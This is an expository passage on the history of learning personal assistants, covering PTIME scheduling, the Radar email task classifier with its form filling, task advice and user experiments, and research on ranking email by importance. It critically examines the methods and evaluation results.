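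If Alice reads a list of ten schedules from the top and takes the third, she has probably rejected the first two, so those two pairwise preferences are sound. The other seven pairs involve schedules she may not have read. If she takes the first schedule, all nine pairs are doubtful for the same reason.

This habit, combined with lists that usually had an acceptable schedule near the top, could explain most of what SRI observed. Users would be satisfied because they quickly found something acceptable. Elicited and random weights would appear equally good, and the learner would mostly confirm its initial ranking. This would also explain why the learner converged in the artificial experiments, where the feedback consistently followed the known model.

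The explanation is plausible, but Berry and colleagues offered it only as a possibility. Showing different users the same schedules in different orders could test it. People who look for the best schedule should pick it wherever it appears, while people who take the first acceptable one should pick more often from the top. If position affected their choices, the learner could use only the comparisons with schedules above the one the user picked. These comparisons would be more reliable but much fewer, and there would be none when the user picked the first schedule.

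#### Preferences that the questions create

The weak correlation between elicited and "true" preferences could also come from asking, since questions can change or create preferences. Berry and colleagues cited the observation that people feel obliged to fill in a form field simply because it is there. PTIME's setup screens could have had a similar effect, even though users could skip them. Someone who had never thought about how much the location of meetings mattered might still have put location in one of the four groups, and the linear program would have treated that answer like any other.

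This would explain why answers given during setup were a poor guide to what people wanted later. It would not by itself explain why learning from actual choices failed to converge, although the lists of schedules may have influenced users too. PTIME let people reject a whole list and revise their request, partly because seeing the options could change what they asked for. So users sometimes had no settled preference for the program to learn until they had seen what was possible.

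A researcher could test how much the way of asking affects people's answers by asking the same people about the same criteria on two occasions, using both sorting screens and sample schedules each time. The way of asking would be shaping the preferences if answers were stable with each method but differed between methods. If answers varied just as much when the method stayed the same, they would be unreliable.

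The correlation may have been weak partly because the linear program had to turn a rough order into exact weights. If so, more detailed questions should help. SRI was investigating methods from decision theory that would ask people directly how strongly two criteria complement or replace each other, though these would take users more effort. In later studies of elicitation interfaces, Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues found that people liked to explore how their interests and preferences affected the desirability of different outcomes, but did not want to put in effort that seemed unnecessary. A PTIME user who already had an acceptable schedule among the first three might well have thought a longer questionnaire unnecessary.

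### The case for the model

Berry and colleagues still considered the model a success in several respects. Interviews with users indicated that it could express their preferences well enough for typical office meetings. PTIME could search for schedules with it at an acceptable speed, though there was room for improvement. It required little of users and worked with their existing calendars, which the designers considered important for adoption. Even poor weights did not make users less satisfied.

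The interviews support the choice of criteria but do not show that people need the pair weights. To show that, SRI would have had to compare the 28-coefficient model with a plain weighted sum of the same seven criteria. Poor weights did no harm, which is good for users but weakens the evidence for learning. If users are equally satisfied with good and bad weights, their satisfaction cannot show that PTIME has learned the right ones. Their growing trust cannot show it either, because it may have come from getting used to the program. A comparison with people using a version of PTIME that did not learn could have separated the effect of learning from that of familiarity.

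The researchers' strongest argument rested on their early hope that users would let PTIME make more decisions alone, which they might do if its first suggestion were consistently acceptable. Accurate weights would then matter much more. Suppose each of the first three schedules has a 70% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. A user choosing among them will find an acceptable one 97% of the time, but a program that automatically books the first will make a mistake 30% of the time. If the first schedule's chance of being acceptable rose to 95%, a user choosing from the list would hardly notice, but the program's error rate would fall to 5%.

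The finding that PTIME became good at suggesting the most preferred schedules is therefore encouraging, even though its full ranking was inexact. But Berry and colleagues do not make clear whether that result came from artificial feedback or from people. If it came from people who took the first acceptable schedule, some schedules may have counted as most preferred because they were at the top of the list.

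## How Radar found tasks in email and suggested an order for them, 2003–2008

PTIME had to infer what a person wanted from what they clicked, and its developers often could not tell whether the inference was right. Emailed requests can give a program clearer evidence. If a colleague asks a webmaster to change a phone number and the program enters the wrong one, the webmaster replaces it with the number in the message. This correction has little to do with taste, and anyone can check it against the message.

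Radar's researchers spent part of the project's first year teaching it to classify email, according to Computerworld's *The cognitive personal assistant*. Horvitz (1999) had already described a program called Lookout, which searched a newly opened message for the date and time of an event and helped the user enter an appointment. Radar's designers wanted it to cover many kinds of office tasks besides appointments.

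### From a message to a completed form

Tomasic, Simmons and Zimmerman (2007), in *Learning Information Intent via Observation*, give the example of a webmaster who receives a request to change Leah Davies' phone number to 555-1212. As Freed and colleagues describe it, Radar processed such a message in four steps:

1. It reduced words to their stems, so that "change", "changed" and "changing" counted as one term, and removed very common words such as "the".
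2. It marked names, times and other useful phrases. One program converted expressions such as "next week" into calendar dates, and another recognized the names of rooms.
3. It classified the message by the type of task it contained, in this case a change to a person's record.
4. It extracted the details for that type of task: Leah, Davies and 555-1212.

A component called the Virtual Information Officer (VIO) used these results to prepare a web form. It had to choose the right form, find Leah's record and enter the new number in the right field, using a separate learning method for each task. VIO ranked the forms with boosted decision trees, a series of trees in which each new one gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. It found the record by comparing names and other values in the message with those in the database. It used conditional random fields, which label each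 word partly by its neighbors, to fill in the form.

The webmaster then checked the form, corrected any mistakes and submitted it. If a prediction had low confidence, VIO left that part of the form unchanged. If there were no confident predictions, the webmaster filled in an ordinary form by hand.

### How well the classifier recognized tasks

Radar's designers assumed they knew the types of tasks in a user's job. The classifier could then make a separate yes-or-no decision about each type, so one message might receive several labels or none. But it could not count tasks of the same type, so a message asking for changes to two people's phone numbers would receive only one label.

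For these decisions, Radar used regularized logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the message has a certain feature, such as a particular word, and 0 if it doesn't. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose b is −3 and the weights are 1.5 for "phone", 1.2 for "change" and 0.8 for "number". A message with all three words has an s of 0.5 and a 62% probability of containing the task. A message with only "phone" has an 18% probability.

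"Regularized" means that the training method penalizes large weights. Without this penalty, if the only training message that mentions Davies is a request for a new phone number, the classifier might give "Davies" a large weight and treat later messages about Davies as similar requests. Radar had classifiers for a message's body, headers and links. It updated them incrementally and combined their results.

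Freed and colleagues reported an accuracy of at least 0.90 for every task type, but a macro-averaged F1 of only 0.67. A macro average gives each task type equal weight, however rare it is. Accuracy is most misleading when a task type is rare, as these invented results for 120 messages show:

| Task type | Messages with the task | Found | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
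| Common | 30 | 27 | 3 | 3 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Rare | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 97.5% | 0.40 |

The classifier misses two of the three tasks of the rare type, and half its suggestions for that type are wrong. It is still more accurate on the rare type than on the common one because nearly all of its correct decisions are about messages that plainly don't contain the task. The macro-averaged F1 is 0.65, but pooling the decisions for both types gives 0.86 because the common type then dominates.

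Results from August 2008 show the same effect. Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues (2009), in *The Design and Evaluation of User Interfaces*, report that a set of 123 messages had 102 correct labels, covering eight task types. The classifier found 47 of them and added 6 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.46 and a pooled F1 of 0.61. It judged every message against every type, which made 984 decisions, and 61 were wrong. Its accuracy was therefore 94%, even though it missed more than half the labels.

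The same technology sorted maintenance reports for the US Navy's F/A-18 aircraft. In a test on more than 6,500 reports, its pooled F1 was 0.84 for the kind of task and 0.72 for priority on a five-point scale. Because these scores are pooled, they can't be compared directly with the 0.67 for office email. The Navy found the scores good enough to put the technology into operational use.

### How completed forms became training examples

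Training a program to extract names and numbers normally requires an expert to label them in many messages. Tomasic and colleagues wanted to get these labels from the webmaster's ordinary work. VIO recorded the form the webmaster used, the record they changed and the values in the form. It then searched the original message for text resembling each value.

In Leah's case, VIO would find her first name, last name and new phone number in the message and label them accordingly. The form would also show her office and email address, but these would produce no labels because the message doesn't mention them. If the webmaster replaced a wrong number that VIO had proposed, the replacement would become a training example, as would any suggestion the webmaster accepted. The researchers called this process "domestication", and the person filling in the forms did not have to know that VIO was learning.

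They tested the method on 234 requests from a professional webmaster's saved mail, using the first 195 for training and the last 39 for testing. In the training messages, 97% of the automatic labels matched labels made by hand, and the method found 93% of the handmade ones. It did worse when the form changed how a value was written. Only 74% of the automatic labels for office phone numbers matched the handmade ones, because the form turned "412.555.1212" into "(412) 555 1212". The method also could not match "Next Monday" in a message with "4/17/06" on a form.

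VIO's success in extracting values from the 39 test messages varied greatly by field:

| Field | Training examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 198 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Email address | 83 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Office phone | 47 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Personal web address | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Fax number | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Tomasic and colleagues estimated that VIO needed about 30 examples of a field to extract it well. Nine fax numbers were too few, but the 44 personal web addresses should have been enough. However, the forms had separate fields for the web addresses of people, organizations and news items, and VIO trained a separate extractor for each. Every personal web address was therefore a negative example for the other two extractors, and none of the three learned to recognize a web address. The researchers suggested letting several fields share one extractor, which would probably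 help more than collecting more messages.

VIO chose the right form much more reliably. After training, it ranked the correct form first or second for all but one of the test requests. Choosing a form is an easier problem because every completed request supplies an example, with the form the webmaster used as the correct answer.

Learning from completed forms had some of the same weaknesses as learning from selected meeting times. VIO could connect a form with a message only if the webmaster opened the form through a link in that message. A webmaster who went straight to the website's own form left no training example, just as PTIME's users left none when they entered meetings by hand. An overlooked mistake was worse than a missing example because VIO would learn from it. If VIO copied an old phone number from a message into the form and the webmaster submitted it, VIO would label the old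 number as correct. The experiment could not measure this problem because the person processing the requests completed every form correctly.

### Why VIO preferred to leave a field blank

VIO favored precision over recall. Freed and colleagues reasoned that approving a correct suggestion takes much less effort than repairing a wrong one, and that a missing suggestion leaves the user with exactly as much work as having no assistant.

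This comparison implies a minimum probability for making a suggestion. Let a be the time needed to approve a correct suggestion, r the time to repair a wrong one and h the time to fill in the field by hand. A suggestion that is right with probability p saves time on average if

p × a + (1 − p) × r < h, or p > (r − h) / (r − a)

If approval takes 2 seconds, filling in the field takes 10 and repairing a mistake takes 14, VIO should make any suggestion with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. But if the user overlooks a tenth of the wrong suggestions, and each of those takes five minutes to fix later, the average repair time rises to about 43 seconds and the minimum probability to 80%. In this example, VIO needs high precision almost entirely because users don't notice some mistakes.

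The best balance also depends on what the program does with its predictions. When VIO searched for Leah's record, false extractions did less harm, because a word that isn't anyone's name usually matches nothing in the database, but missing her name could make the record impossible to find. VIO therefore used a second version of its extractors for this search, tuned to favor recall over precision. The tuning method came from *NER systems that suit user's preferences* (Minkov, Wang and colleagues, 2006), which showed how to shift the balance of an extractor that was already trained. The second version helped most in the early stages, when the ordinary extractors still missed many values.

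Radar's email classifier also favored precision because the users in the conference-planning tests were new to the work. Faulring and colleagues feared that these users would not recognize false tasks and would waste time on them. The researchers thought that higher recall might suit experienced users, who can discard a false task quickly. But too many false tasks could undermine even experienced users' confidence in the system.

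In separate experiments with people, VIO reduced the time needed to process requests by an average of 17% compared with an ordinary form system. Tomasic and colleagues thought VIO was useful partly because it performed best on common fields, where there was the most time to save.

### Making wrong suggestions cheap to ignore

The harm a wrong suggestion can do depends on the interface as well as the learning method. Radar's most important rule was that it should generally not take any action visible to other people without the user's approval. In an early example Scott Fahlman gave Computerworld, if a colleague asked for some slides, Radar would draft a reply and ask the manager to accept it. The MIT calendar agent had let users set a confidence threshold above which it acted alone. Radar's rule meant that it could not send a message without approval even when it was very confident, so a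 mistake could embarrass the user or reveal private information only if the user had approved it.

Radar displayed the tasks it found in an "action list", where the user could delete false tasks and add missed ones. Messages without a recognized task remained visible in separate tables, along with the first words of their text. One of these tables drew the user's attention to messages that probably contained a task whose type the classifier could not confidently identify. Low recall was less harmful as a result, because the user could still see the messages whose tasks Radar had missed.

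The forms made mistakes easy to find and undo. Radar showed the old value of each field beside the current one and put a thick border around every field that had changed. If it had wrongly changed the number of projectors in a meeting room to 1, the user could press a button to restore the old number. Radar also highlighted the words in the message from which it had taken each value, so a relevant phrase without a highlight suggested that Radar had missed something.

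### Three kinds of advice on what to do next

Radar's Multitask Coordination Assistant advised users where to start on their list of tasks. It planned for deadlines one to eight hours away.

One part of this assistant reminded users of neglected tasks. It learned which sequences of tasks were productive, tracked the user's progress and sent an alert when an important, urgent task was not advancing. Because reminders can disrupt work, it tried to wait until the user was between tasks. Radar also warned users if they began a critical task much earlier than experts had, or had not begun it by the time most experts had.

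A second part learned from experts' actions what order to suggest for the tasks. In the conference-planning work, for example, Radar recommended entering all the new information about rooms and events before running the scheduling program. Each run took time and cost money, so it made sense to run the program only once, but a newcomer would probably not know this.

To learn the order, Radar used a hidden naive Bayes classifier. An ordinary naive Bayes classifier estimates how likely an outcome c is, given features f₁ to fₙ, by multiplying separate probabilities:

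score of c = P(c) × P(f₁ | c) × … × P(fₙ | c)

It treats the features as independent once the outcome is fixed. Suppose that experts usually enter room data when they have just started work and have not yet computed a schedule. These two features nearly always occur together, but the ordinary classifier counts them as two separate pieces of evidence. If each is three times as likely when entering room data is the right next step, together they multiply the odds by nine, although the second adds almost nothing to the first. The hidden version replaces each P(fᵢ | c) with a weighted average of its probabilities given each of the other features:

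sum of wᵢⱼ × P(fᵢ | fⱼ, c) over all j other than i

The formula accounts for how features occur together without making the program learn a probability for every combination, which would take far more examples. Radar then ranked the waiting tasks using what Freed and colleagues call a simple voting method, and updated the ranking as tasks became more or less urgent.

Radar also added tasks to the plan that had not come up yet. For example, after computing a new conference schedule, the user would need to change the catering and equipment orders, which could take 20 to 30 minutes. Radar included this work from the start so that the user had a more realistic idea of how much time was left.

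The third kind of advice was what to drop or shorten when there was too little time for everything. Varakantham and Smith (2008), in *Linear Relaxation Techniques for Task Management in Uncertain Settings*, gave each task a range of possible durations and a formula for the quality of the result:

quality = a × minutes spent + b

For example, suppose that the user has 60 minutes left for three tasks:

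| Task | Minimum time | Maximum time | Quality, if done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reschedule a session | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 × minutes |
| Write a status report | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 × minutes |
| Correct the website | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 × minutes |

Dropping the website and spending 30 minutes on each of the other two tasks gives a total quality of 150. Keeping all three, with 30, 20 and 10 minutes, gives 140, so Radar should advise the user to drop the website. If correcting the website at all were worth an extra 15 points, keeping all three would give 155, and Radar should instead advise spending less time on the report and the website.

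The actual problem was harder because tasks could take longer than planned or create new ones. Varakantham and Smith tested two new methods that planned for this uncertainty against simpler methods on 40 computer-generated problems, most of which left time for only 10% to 60% of the tasks. The average quality of the new methods' results was 67% and 89% higher than that of a method that only reacted to events, and 35% and 52% higher than that of a method that planned ahead using average durations.

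These gains are large, but the researchers measured quality with formulas they generated at random, so the results don't show whether a person would agree with the choice of tasks to drop. The methods also had to start from an order of tasks. On five of the smaller problems, the best possible order gave better results than the researchers' simple one every time, so a poor order from the expert model would also have made the advice on what to drop worse.

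### What came from the user and what came from experts

Freed and colleagues designed the email classifier to learn separately for each user what counted as a task, and VIO learned from the forms that its own user completed. But Radar learned the order of tasks from experts, who did the two-hour conference-planning job with three sets of messages while Radar recorded their actions and gave no advice on the order. It then suggested the learned order to novices. It learned mainly working speed from the novices, and adjusted the planned durations to match.

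This division made sense for a new user, who has no habits from which a program could learn a good order. The experts' order also included facts about the job, such as the need to collect room data before computing a schedule. In the tests, even the email models were trained beforehand, because each participant worked for only two hours. The project also had a more personal aim. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Reflective Agents with Distributed Adaptive Reasoning*, Radar should improve through normal use, without special training for the user or tuning by experts.

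An order learned from experts can also include habits that have nothing to do with the job. Suppose most experts answered conference speakers' questions before correcting the website, although either order would have worked. Radar would list the questions first, just as it listed room data before the schedule. Its designers had considered a branching diagram showing which tasks really depended on others, but decided it would confuse people more than it helped. They reduced the harm by letting users work in any order, and Radar didn't warn them about deviations that made no difference.

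Faulring and colleagues expected that in a real office this part of Radar would keep learning from its user's choices, and could learn, for example, that someone prefers to correct the website first. But whenever the user finished a task, Radar offered a link to the next one it suggested. If users followed these links just because the suggestions were good enough, the program would relearn the experts' habits and treat them as the user's own preferences.

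## Radar's tests with human participants and what they measured

The Radar project regularly tested whether its learning programs helped people get more work done. According to Faulring and colleagues, about 400 people took part in four large experiments over three years, and another 300 in smaller ones. The project's contract required the test to stay the same from year to year, so that the scores would show progress.

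### An absent conference organizer

Participants took over a fictional four-day academic conference, with more than 130 talks and posters, from Blake Randal, an organizer who could no longer do the job. They had to read the 119 messages in Blake's inbox and finish as much of the remaining work as they could. Some messages stated a task outright, such as correcting a misspelled name on the website. Others only implied one. If a speaker was going to arrive late, for example, the participant had to move the session and post the new schedule. About a third of the messages had nothing to do with the conference. The messages also reported a crisis, such as the loss of a block of rooms where Blake had already scheduled sessions.

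The participants had no experience of this kind of work and knew nothing about Radar. They trained for about two hours and then worked for two. The researchers gave them more work than they could finish, because a test that many people completed could not have distinguished good results from very good ones.

Evaluators from outside the project set the scoring rules and designed the sets of messages, so the developers could not tailor Radar to particular messages. Scores ranged from 0 to 1. The conference schedule counted for two thirds of the score, and the website and a status report to the conference chair counted for one sixth each. Participants lost points for overspending and for asking people to give up rooms they had reserved.

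According to *The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006), the evaluators and the Radar team agreed in advance on limits for the crisis, partly to ensure the test measured what Radar was supposed to do. The messages were also written with Radar's learning programs in mind. Radar would presumably help less in an office where most email asks for other kinds of work.

The team considered using people's own email but decided against it. According to Faulring and colleagues, people's workloads differ so much that their results would have been hard to compare, and the researchers would have had to protect the privacy of the participants and everyone who had written to them. The project also looked for an existing collection of email about organizing a conference. But removing the names from such a collection isn't enough, since subtle details can still identify people,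 and Steinfeld and colleagues describe the project's earlier attempts at anonymizing email as haphazard. Instead, undergraduate English majors wrote most of the messages, with instructions to leave in their natural mistakes.

### The scores in years 2 and 3

Freed and colleagues compared people using Radar with people using ordinary office software. In year 3 they added a group that had ordinary software and a human assistant. The assistant, one of ten members of the experiment team, shared the work and reminded the participant of urgent tasks. Some Radar users had a version that had already learned from a period of simulated use, while the others had an untrained version.

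| Condition | Year 2: participants | Year 2: score | Year 3: participants | Year 3: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 18 | 0.402 | 31 | 0.409 |
| Ordinary software and a human assistant | – | – | 20 | 0.525 |
| Radar without learning | 18 | 0.509 | 42 | 0.534 |
| Radar with learning | 18 | 0.630 | 32 | 0.705 |

Radar with learning did better than every alternative, by margins far too large to be chance. The difference between the two versions of Radar measures what learning contributed:

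- year 2: 0.630 − 0.509 = 0.121
- year 3: 0.705 − 0.534 = 0.171
- growth: 0.171 / 0.121 = 1.41

This is the source of the 41% increase that Freed and colleagues reported. That figure is the growth in a difference, while the scores of people using Radar with learning rose by only 12%. The results fit the researchers' prediction that learning would contribute more each year because the system was improving, without any additional training. Scores with ordinary software were almost the same in both years, so the second test was probably about as hard as the first. The small improvement in scores with Radar without learning was not statistically significant.

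Even without learning, Radar raised the year 3 score by 0.125 over ordinary software, slightly more than a human assistant did. This probably reflects the design of the test more than the abilities of human assistants. Two thirds of the score depended on the schedule, and both versions of Radar had a program that computed one, while participants with ordinary software had to rearrange the sessions in a spreadsheet. A second person using a spreadsheet helps less with that task than an optimizer does. The assistants also lacked the knowledge that comes from years of working with Blake, such as which speakers would complain about an early session.

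#### Other results for year 2

Publications differ slightly on the size of the learning effect in year 2 and widely on the size of Radar's other benefits. Steinfeld and colleagues first reported a year 2 test with 107 messages, three-hour sessions and groups of 29, 34 and 32. In *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System* (2007), Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues rescored the same data with a new version of the scoring rules. Freed and colleagues describe 119 messages, four-hour sessions and groups of 18, so their figures probably come from a different run.

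| Source of the year 2 scores | Ordinary software | Radar without learning | Radar with learning | Gain from learning | Gain from the rest of Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinfeld and colleagues, first scoring | 0.507 | 0.534 | 0.633 | 0.099 | 0.027 |
| Steinfeld and colleagues, second scoring | 0.452 | 0.492 | 0.605 | 0.113 | 0.040 |
| Freed and colleagues | 0.402 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.121 | 0.107 |

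The gain from learning stays close to 0.11 in all three rows, while the gain from the rest of Radar varies fourfold and, under the first scoring, was not significant at the usual 5% level. Steinfeld and colleagues tested ordinary software in the fall of 2005 and both versions of Radar the following spring, so the people in the first group may have differed from the others. The comparison between the two versions of Radar doesn't have this problem, so it is more trustworthy.

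Learning also changed what people chose to work on. In Steinfeld and colleagues' test, most of the gain came from better schedules and from posting them on the website, a task Radar could learn to do in batches. People using ordinary software concentrated on correcting individual entries on the website, perhaps because they were used to filling in web forms.

Only 28% of people using Radar with learning wrote the status report, compared with 56% of those using Radar without learning. The report counted for one sixth of the score, so this difference lowered the first group's average score by at most 0.28/6, or about 0.05 points. Steinfeld and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to how people divided their time. Radar could flag the report as a task, but this version didn't indicate when to stop working on the schedule and write it.

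### The August 2008 test

The fourth large experiment included the Multitask Coordination Assistant, which suggested an order for the tasks. Faulring, Myers and colleagues (2010), in *Agent-Assisted Task Management that Reduces Email Overload*, summarized the outcome as a 37% better overall score with a quarter of the errors. The scores are in the 2009 article by Faulring and colleagues:

| Condition | Participants | Mean score | Standard deviation |
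|---|---|---|---|
| Radar without learning | 23 | 0.550 | 0.072 |
| Radar with learning, but no advice on order | 28 | 0.706 | 0.063 |
| Radar with learning and advice on order | 28 | 0.754 | 0.035 |

The 37% is how much higher Radar's result was with all its learned models (0.754) than with none (0.550). This experiment had no group with ordinary software. The 37% is not comparable with the 41% from the earlier tests. The same calculation for year 3 would give 32%, or 72% with ordinary software as the baseline.

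Of the 0.204-point improvement, 0.048 came from advice on the order of tasks and 0.156 from the other learned models, such as those that found tasks in email and filled in forms. Given the size of the groups and the spread of their scores, the true gain from the advice is probably between 0.02 and 0.08.

The advice helped the weakest participants most. A few people scored far below the rest in earlier tests and in the group without advice, but nobody in the group with advice did, and the standard deviation of its scores was 44% lower. Of the 28 people who received advice, 25 beat the average of the group without it. A program that passes on experts' knowledge would be expected to help this way, because people who would have found a good order by themselves have less to gain.

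### Learning a job and learning a person

Radar's experiments are much stronger evidence of useful learning than anything PTIME's developers could collect, because the groups of participants were large enough and a version of Radar without learning served as a control. But Radar had learned mostly about the conference rather than about its users' individual preferences.

Steinfeld and colleagues counted as learning only what Radar picked up through normal use. If a programmer had copied the specifications of every building into Radar, the versions with and without learning would both have had them. If Radar asked a user for the capacity of one important room and the user looked it up, only the version with learning kept the answer. In year 2, junior team members who were largely unfamiliar with the learning methods provided this normal use. Radar could learn from them what kinds of tasks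 messages contained, details of rooms and events, and how people who had reserved rooms responded when someone asked for those rooms.

Each participant then worked with a copy of Radar that other people had trained. What it had learned would have been just as useful to any other participant, like the notes a careful predecessor leaves for a new employee. The participants were the people most likely to benefit because they knew nothing about the job, while someone who had organized the conference for ten years would have known much of it already.

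The scoring also left hardly any individual preferences for Radar to discover. The evaluators used one formula for everyone, and the researchers designed the payments so that participants would share its priorities. In year 2, participants could earn up to $20 extra, with $12 for the schedule and $4 each for the website and the report, which is close to the weights in the score. Rewarding everyone for the same goals gave the researchers a clear standard of success, which PTIME's developers never had because they could not observe their users' true preferences.

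Faulring, Myers and Steinfeld (2009), in *Success of an Agent-Assisted System that Reduces Email Overload*, found that participants varied widely in how much of Radar's advice they followed. Some may have preferred their own way of working, while others may have distrusted the advice or not noticed it. Two hours would have been too short for Radar to learn much about their reasons.

A different experiment could separate learning the job from learning the person. Suppose that Alice and Helen both organize conferences and each trains her own copy of Radar for a few months. Each then does comparable work with an untrained copy, with the other's copy and with her own. If the scores averaged 0.53 with the untrained copy, 0.70 with the other's copy and 0.73 with their own, learning the job would account for 0.17 points and learning the person for 0.03. The score would have to reward each of them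 for getting what she herself wanted, so the experiment would still require a way to measure true preferences. Radar's experiments compared only an untrained copy with a copy trained by others, so they provide no estimate of how much learning the person adds.

What a user needs from Radar depends partly on their job. In Freed and colleagues' example of the corporate visit, a copy of Radar trained by one room administrator would probably work for another, but not for someone who only plans to attend the meeting. When users have different jobs, learning the job therefore covers much of what each one needs, but it doesn't help with two administrators who have the same duties and disagree about which requests can wait until tomorrow.

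### What participants thought of Radar

People who did better with Radar did not necessarily like it more. In year 2, Steinfeld and colleagues gave participants a 28-question survey with a scale from 1 to 7. After adjustment, lower numbers meant a more favorable answer. Ordinary software averaged 3.6 for ease of use, and both versions of Radar averaged 4.6. For usefulness, ordinary software averaged 3.2, Radar with learning 3.4 and Radar without learning 4.0. The only significant difference in usefulness was between ordinary software and Radar without learning. Radar users were no more confident than the others that they had done the task well, although their task scores were higher.

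The researchers were not surprised, since they knew this version was awkward to use. They had built it into Microsoft Outlook, which limited what they could do with the interface. Each participant had also used only one set of tools, so they could not compare it with another.

Two of the questions asked whether the software was assisting the user or the user was assisting the software. The answers did not differ significantly between groups.

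Steinfeld, Quinones and colleagues (2007), in *Survey measures for evaluation of cognitive assistants*, used the survey to evaluate two releases of Radar. In 2008, Freed and colleagues reported that Radar users had a far more favorable experience than people with ordinary software. The Radar users found the tasks easier, felt more absorbed in the work and were more confident that they had done it well. They also believed, correctly, that they had completed more of it. In the August 2008 experiment, participants found the test significantly harder if they did not have help from both the email classifier and the Multitask Coordination Assistant.

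Freed and colleagues concluded that people will accept an assistant that recognizes tasks imperfectly, and that a good interface can make up for its mistakes. The change since year 2 fits this conclusion, because learning had already raised scores that year without making Radar seem any easier to use. PTIME's users, by contrast, had been satisfied with a system whose learning nobody could confirm, so satisfaction was a poor measure of learning in both projects.

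#### The period before the assistant is any good

The surveys don't show whether users would tolerate weak performance at the start, a question Freed and colleagues raised. Participants who received a trained copy skipped that period. Those with the untrained version got some idea of what a new user's first day would be like, and in year 3 they did better than people with ordinary software. So Radar might not have set new users back, even before it had learned anything.

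However, these participants had agreed to spend a few hours on the test, were paid for it and had no other tools to return to. An office worker who finds an assistant unhelpful can stop using it, as PTIME's users did when they entered meetings by hand. The year 2 participants who rated untrained Radar less useful than ordinary software still scored slightly higher with it.

The experiments also did not cover the weeks between the first day and the end of training, which might be the most irritating for users. A classifier with no examples may make hardly any suggestions, but one that has seen a handful may start making them while many are still wrong. The user would also have to provide the examples, by correcting forms and deleting false tasks, before getting much in return.

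Freed and colleagues were working on ways to shorten the training, give better help early on, and change the interface as the system became more competent. Their experiments also support letting new users benefit from what a program has learned from their colleagues, as Mitchell's group had proposed for calendars.

### Trouble reports for the US Navy

The Navy used Radar's email technology to sort F/A-18 trouble reports, which is a good example of a system learning a job. In a test on 6,500 reports from only two months, it had pooled F1 scores of 0.84 for the kind of task and 0.72 for priority.

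If every report has one correct priority and the program assigns it exactly one, each mistake counts both as a false alarm for the assigned priority and as a miss for the correct one. Precision, recall and F1 would then all equal the share of reports given the right priority, which would be 72%. At more than 100 reports a day, the program would get about 30 a day wrong. A report placed one step too low reduces the priority score as much as one placed four steps too low, although only the second mistake is likely to delay work on a serious fault.

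Freed and colleagues write that this performance seemed likely to make report handling more efficient, but they give no measurements of time saved.

Trouble reports are easier to learn from than one person's email for at least two reasons. The priority of a fault presumably depends on the aircraft and its missions, so examples from many people can train one model. There are also far more reports. Someone who gets 30 emails a day would need about seven months to receive 6,500, and by then their projects and their idea of what is urgent might have changed.

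## Ranking one person's email by importance, from 2008 to 2026

Radar's classifiers looked for types of tasks, and a second person could usually check the results by reading the message. Importance is harder to check because it depends on who the recipient is and on when they read the message, since people can ignore an urgent request once its deadline has passed. A program that ranks one person's mail therefore needs that person's judgments, but few people take the time to label their messages, and few will share private mail with researchers. Even the emails of the energy company Enron, which many researchers use for tests, don't include the recipients' judgments of importance.

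### Predicting which messages need a reply

Whether a message needs a reply is a narrower question than how important it is, but the answer still depends on the recipient. *Intelligent Email* (Dredze, Brooks and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a message about a client's visit, sent to Merrick and copied to Tahlia. Merrick should reply, but Tahlia probably doesn't have to. Both receive the same text, so a classifier that uses only the text can't be right for both.

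The predictor, built at the University of Pennsylvania, used logistic regression, like Radar's email classifier. It had about 15,000 yes-or-no features, most of which recorded single words. Fewer than 200 described the user's relationship to the message and its sender or looked for signs of a request. Some recorded whether the user was only copied on the message, often replied to the sender or had the sender in their address book. Others recorded question marks and, to catch requests that ended with a period, 30 words typical of questions.

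Four people labeled 2,391 of their own messages by hand and marked about a third as needing a reply. Using past replies as labels would have taken much less work, but the researchers found that people replied erratically. Overwhelmed users often failed to answer messages that they agreed needed an answer, and classifiers trained on their actual replies performed very poorly.

The researchers tested the predictor on each person's mail twice, after training it on that person's other messages and after training it on the other three people's mail:

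| User | F1, trained on own mail | F1, trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Jarvis | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Merrick | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Tahlia | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Simple rules, such as looking for question marks and the word "urgent", had an F1 of 0.52. A new user would thus have had useful predictions on the first day without labeling anything. Although the averages were equal, personal training helped three of the four users. Without Jaeger, the average is 0.74 for personal training and 0.68 for the other kind. The researchers could not explain Jaeger's low score.

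The model for new users, trained on other people's mail, had about three times as many examples as the model trained on a user's own mail. However, it could not use words and addresses, which didn't carry over from one person to another. It could still use features such as "I often reply to this sender", because every user has that kind of relationship with somebody.

To gauge how hard the task was, the researchers compared two people's labels for Tahlia's and Jaeger's mail, which agreed with an F1 of 0.77. The predictor came close to that score for three users, so some of its remaining errors were probably on messages that people would also disagree about.

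### Using contacts to make up for missing labels

In *Mining Social Networks for Personalized Email Prioritization* (2009), Yoo, Yang and colleagues tried to predict importance itself. They recruited 25 people, mostly from one institute at Carnegie Mellon, and asked each to label at least 400 messages within a month on a five-level scale from "absolutely non-important" to "most important". Only seven people labeled more than 200. The researchers trained a separate model for each of the seven, using at most 150 of that person's labeled messages and no mail from anyone else's inbox.

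So few messages are labeled that much new mail comes from senders who don't appear in any labeled message. A program can still learn something about these senders from the unlabeled mail. Yoo and colleagues built a network of each user's contacts, linking two people if either had written to the other. They drew three kinds of information from this network.

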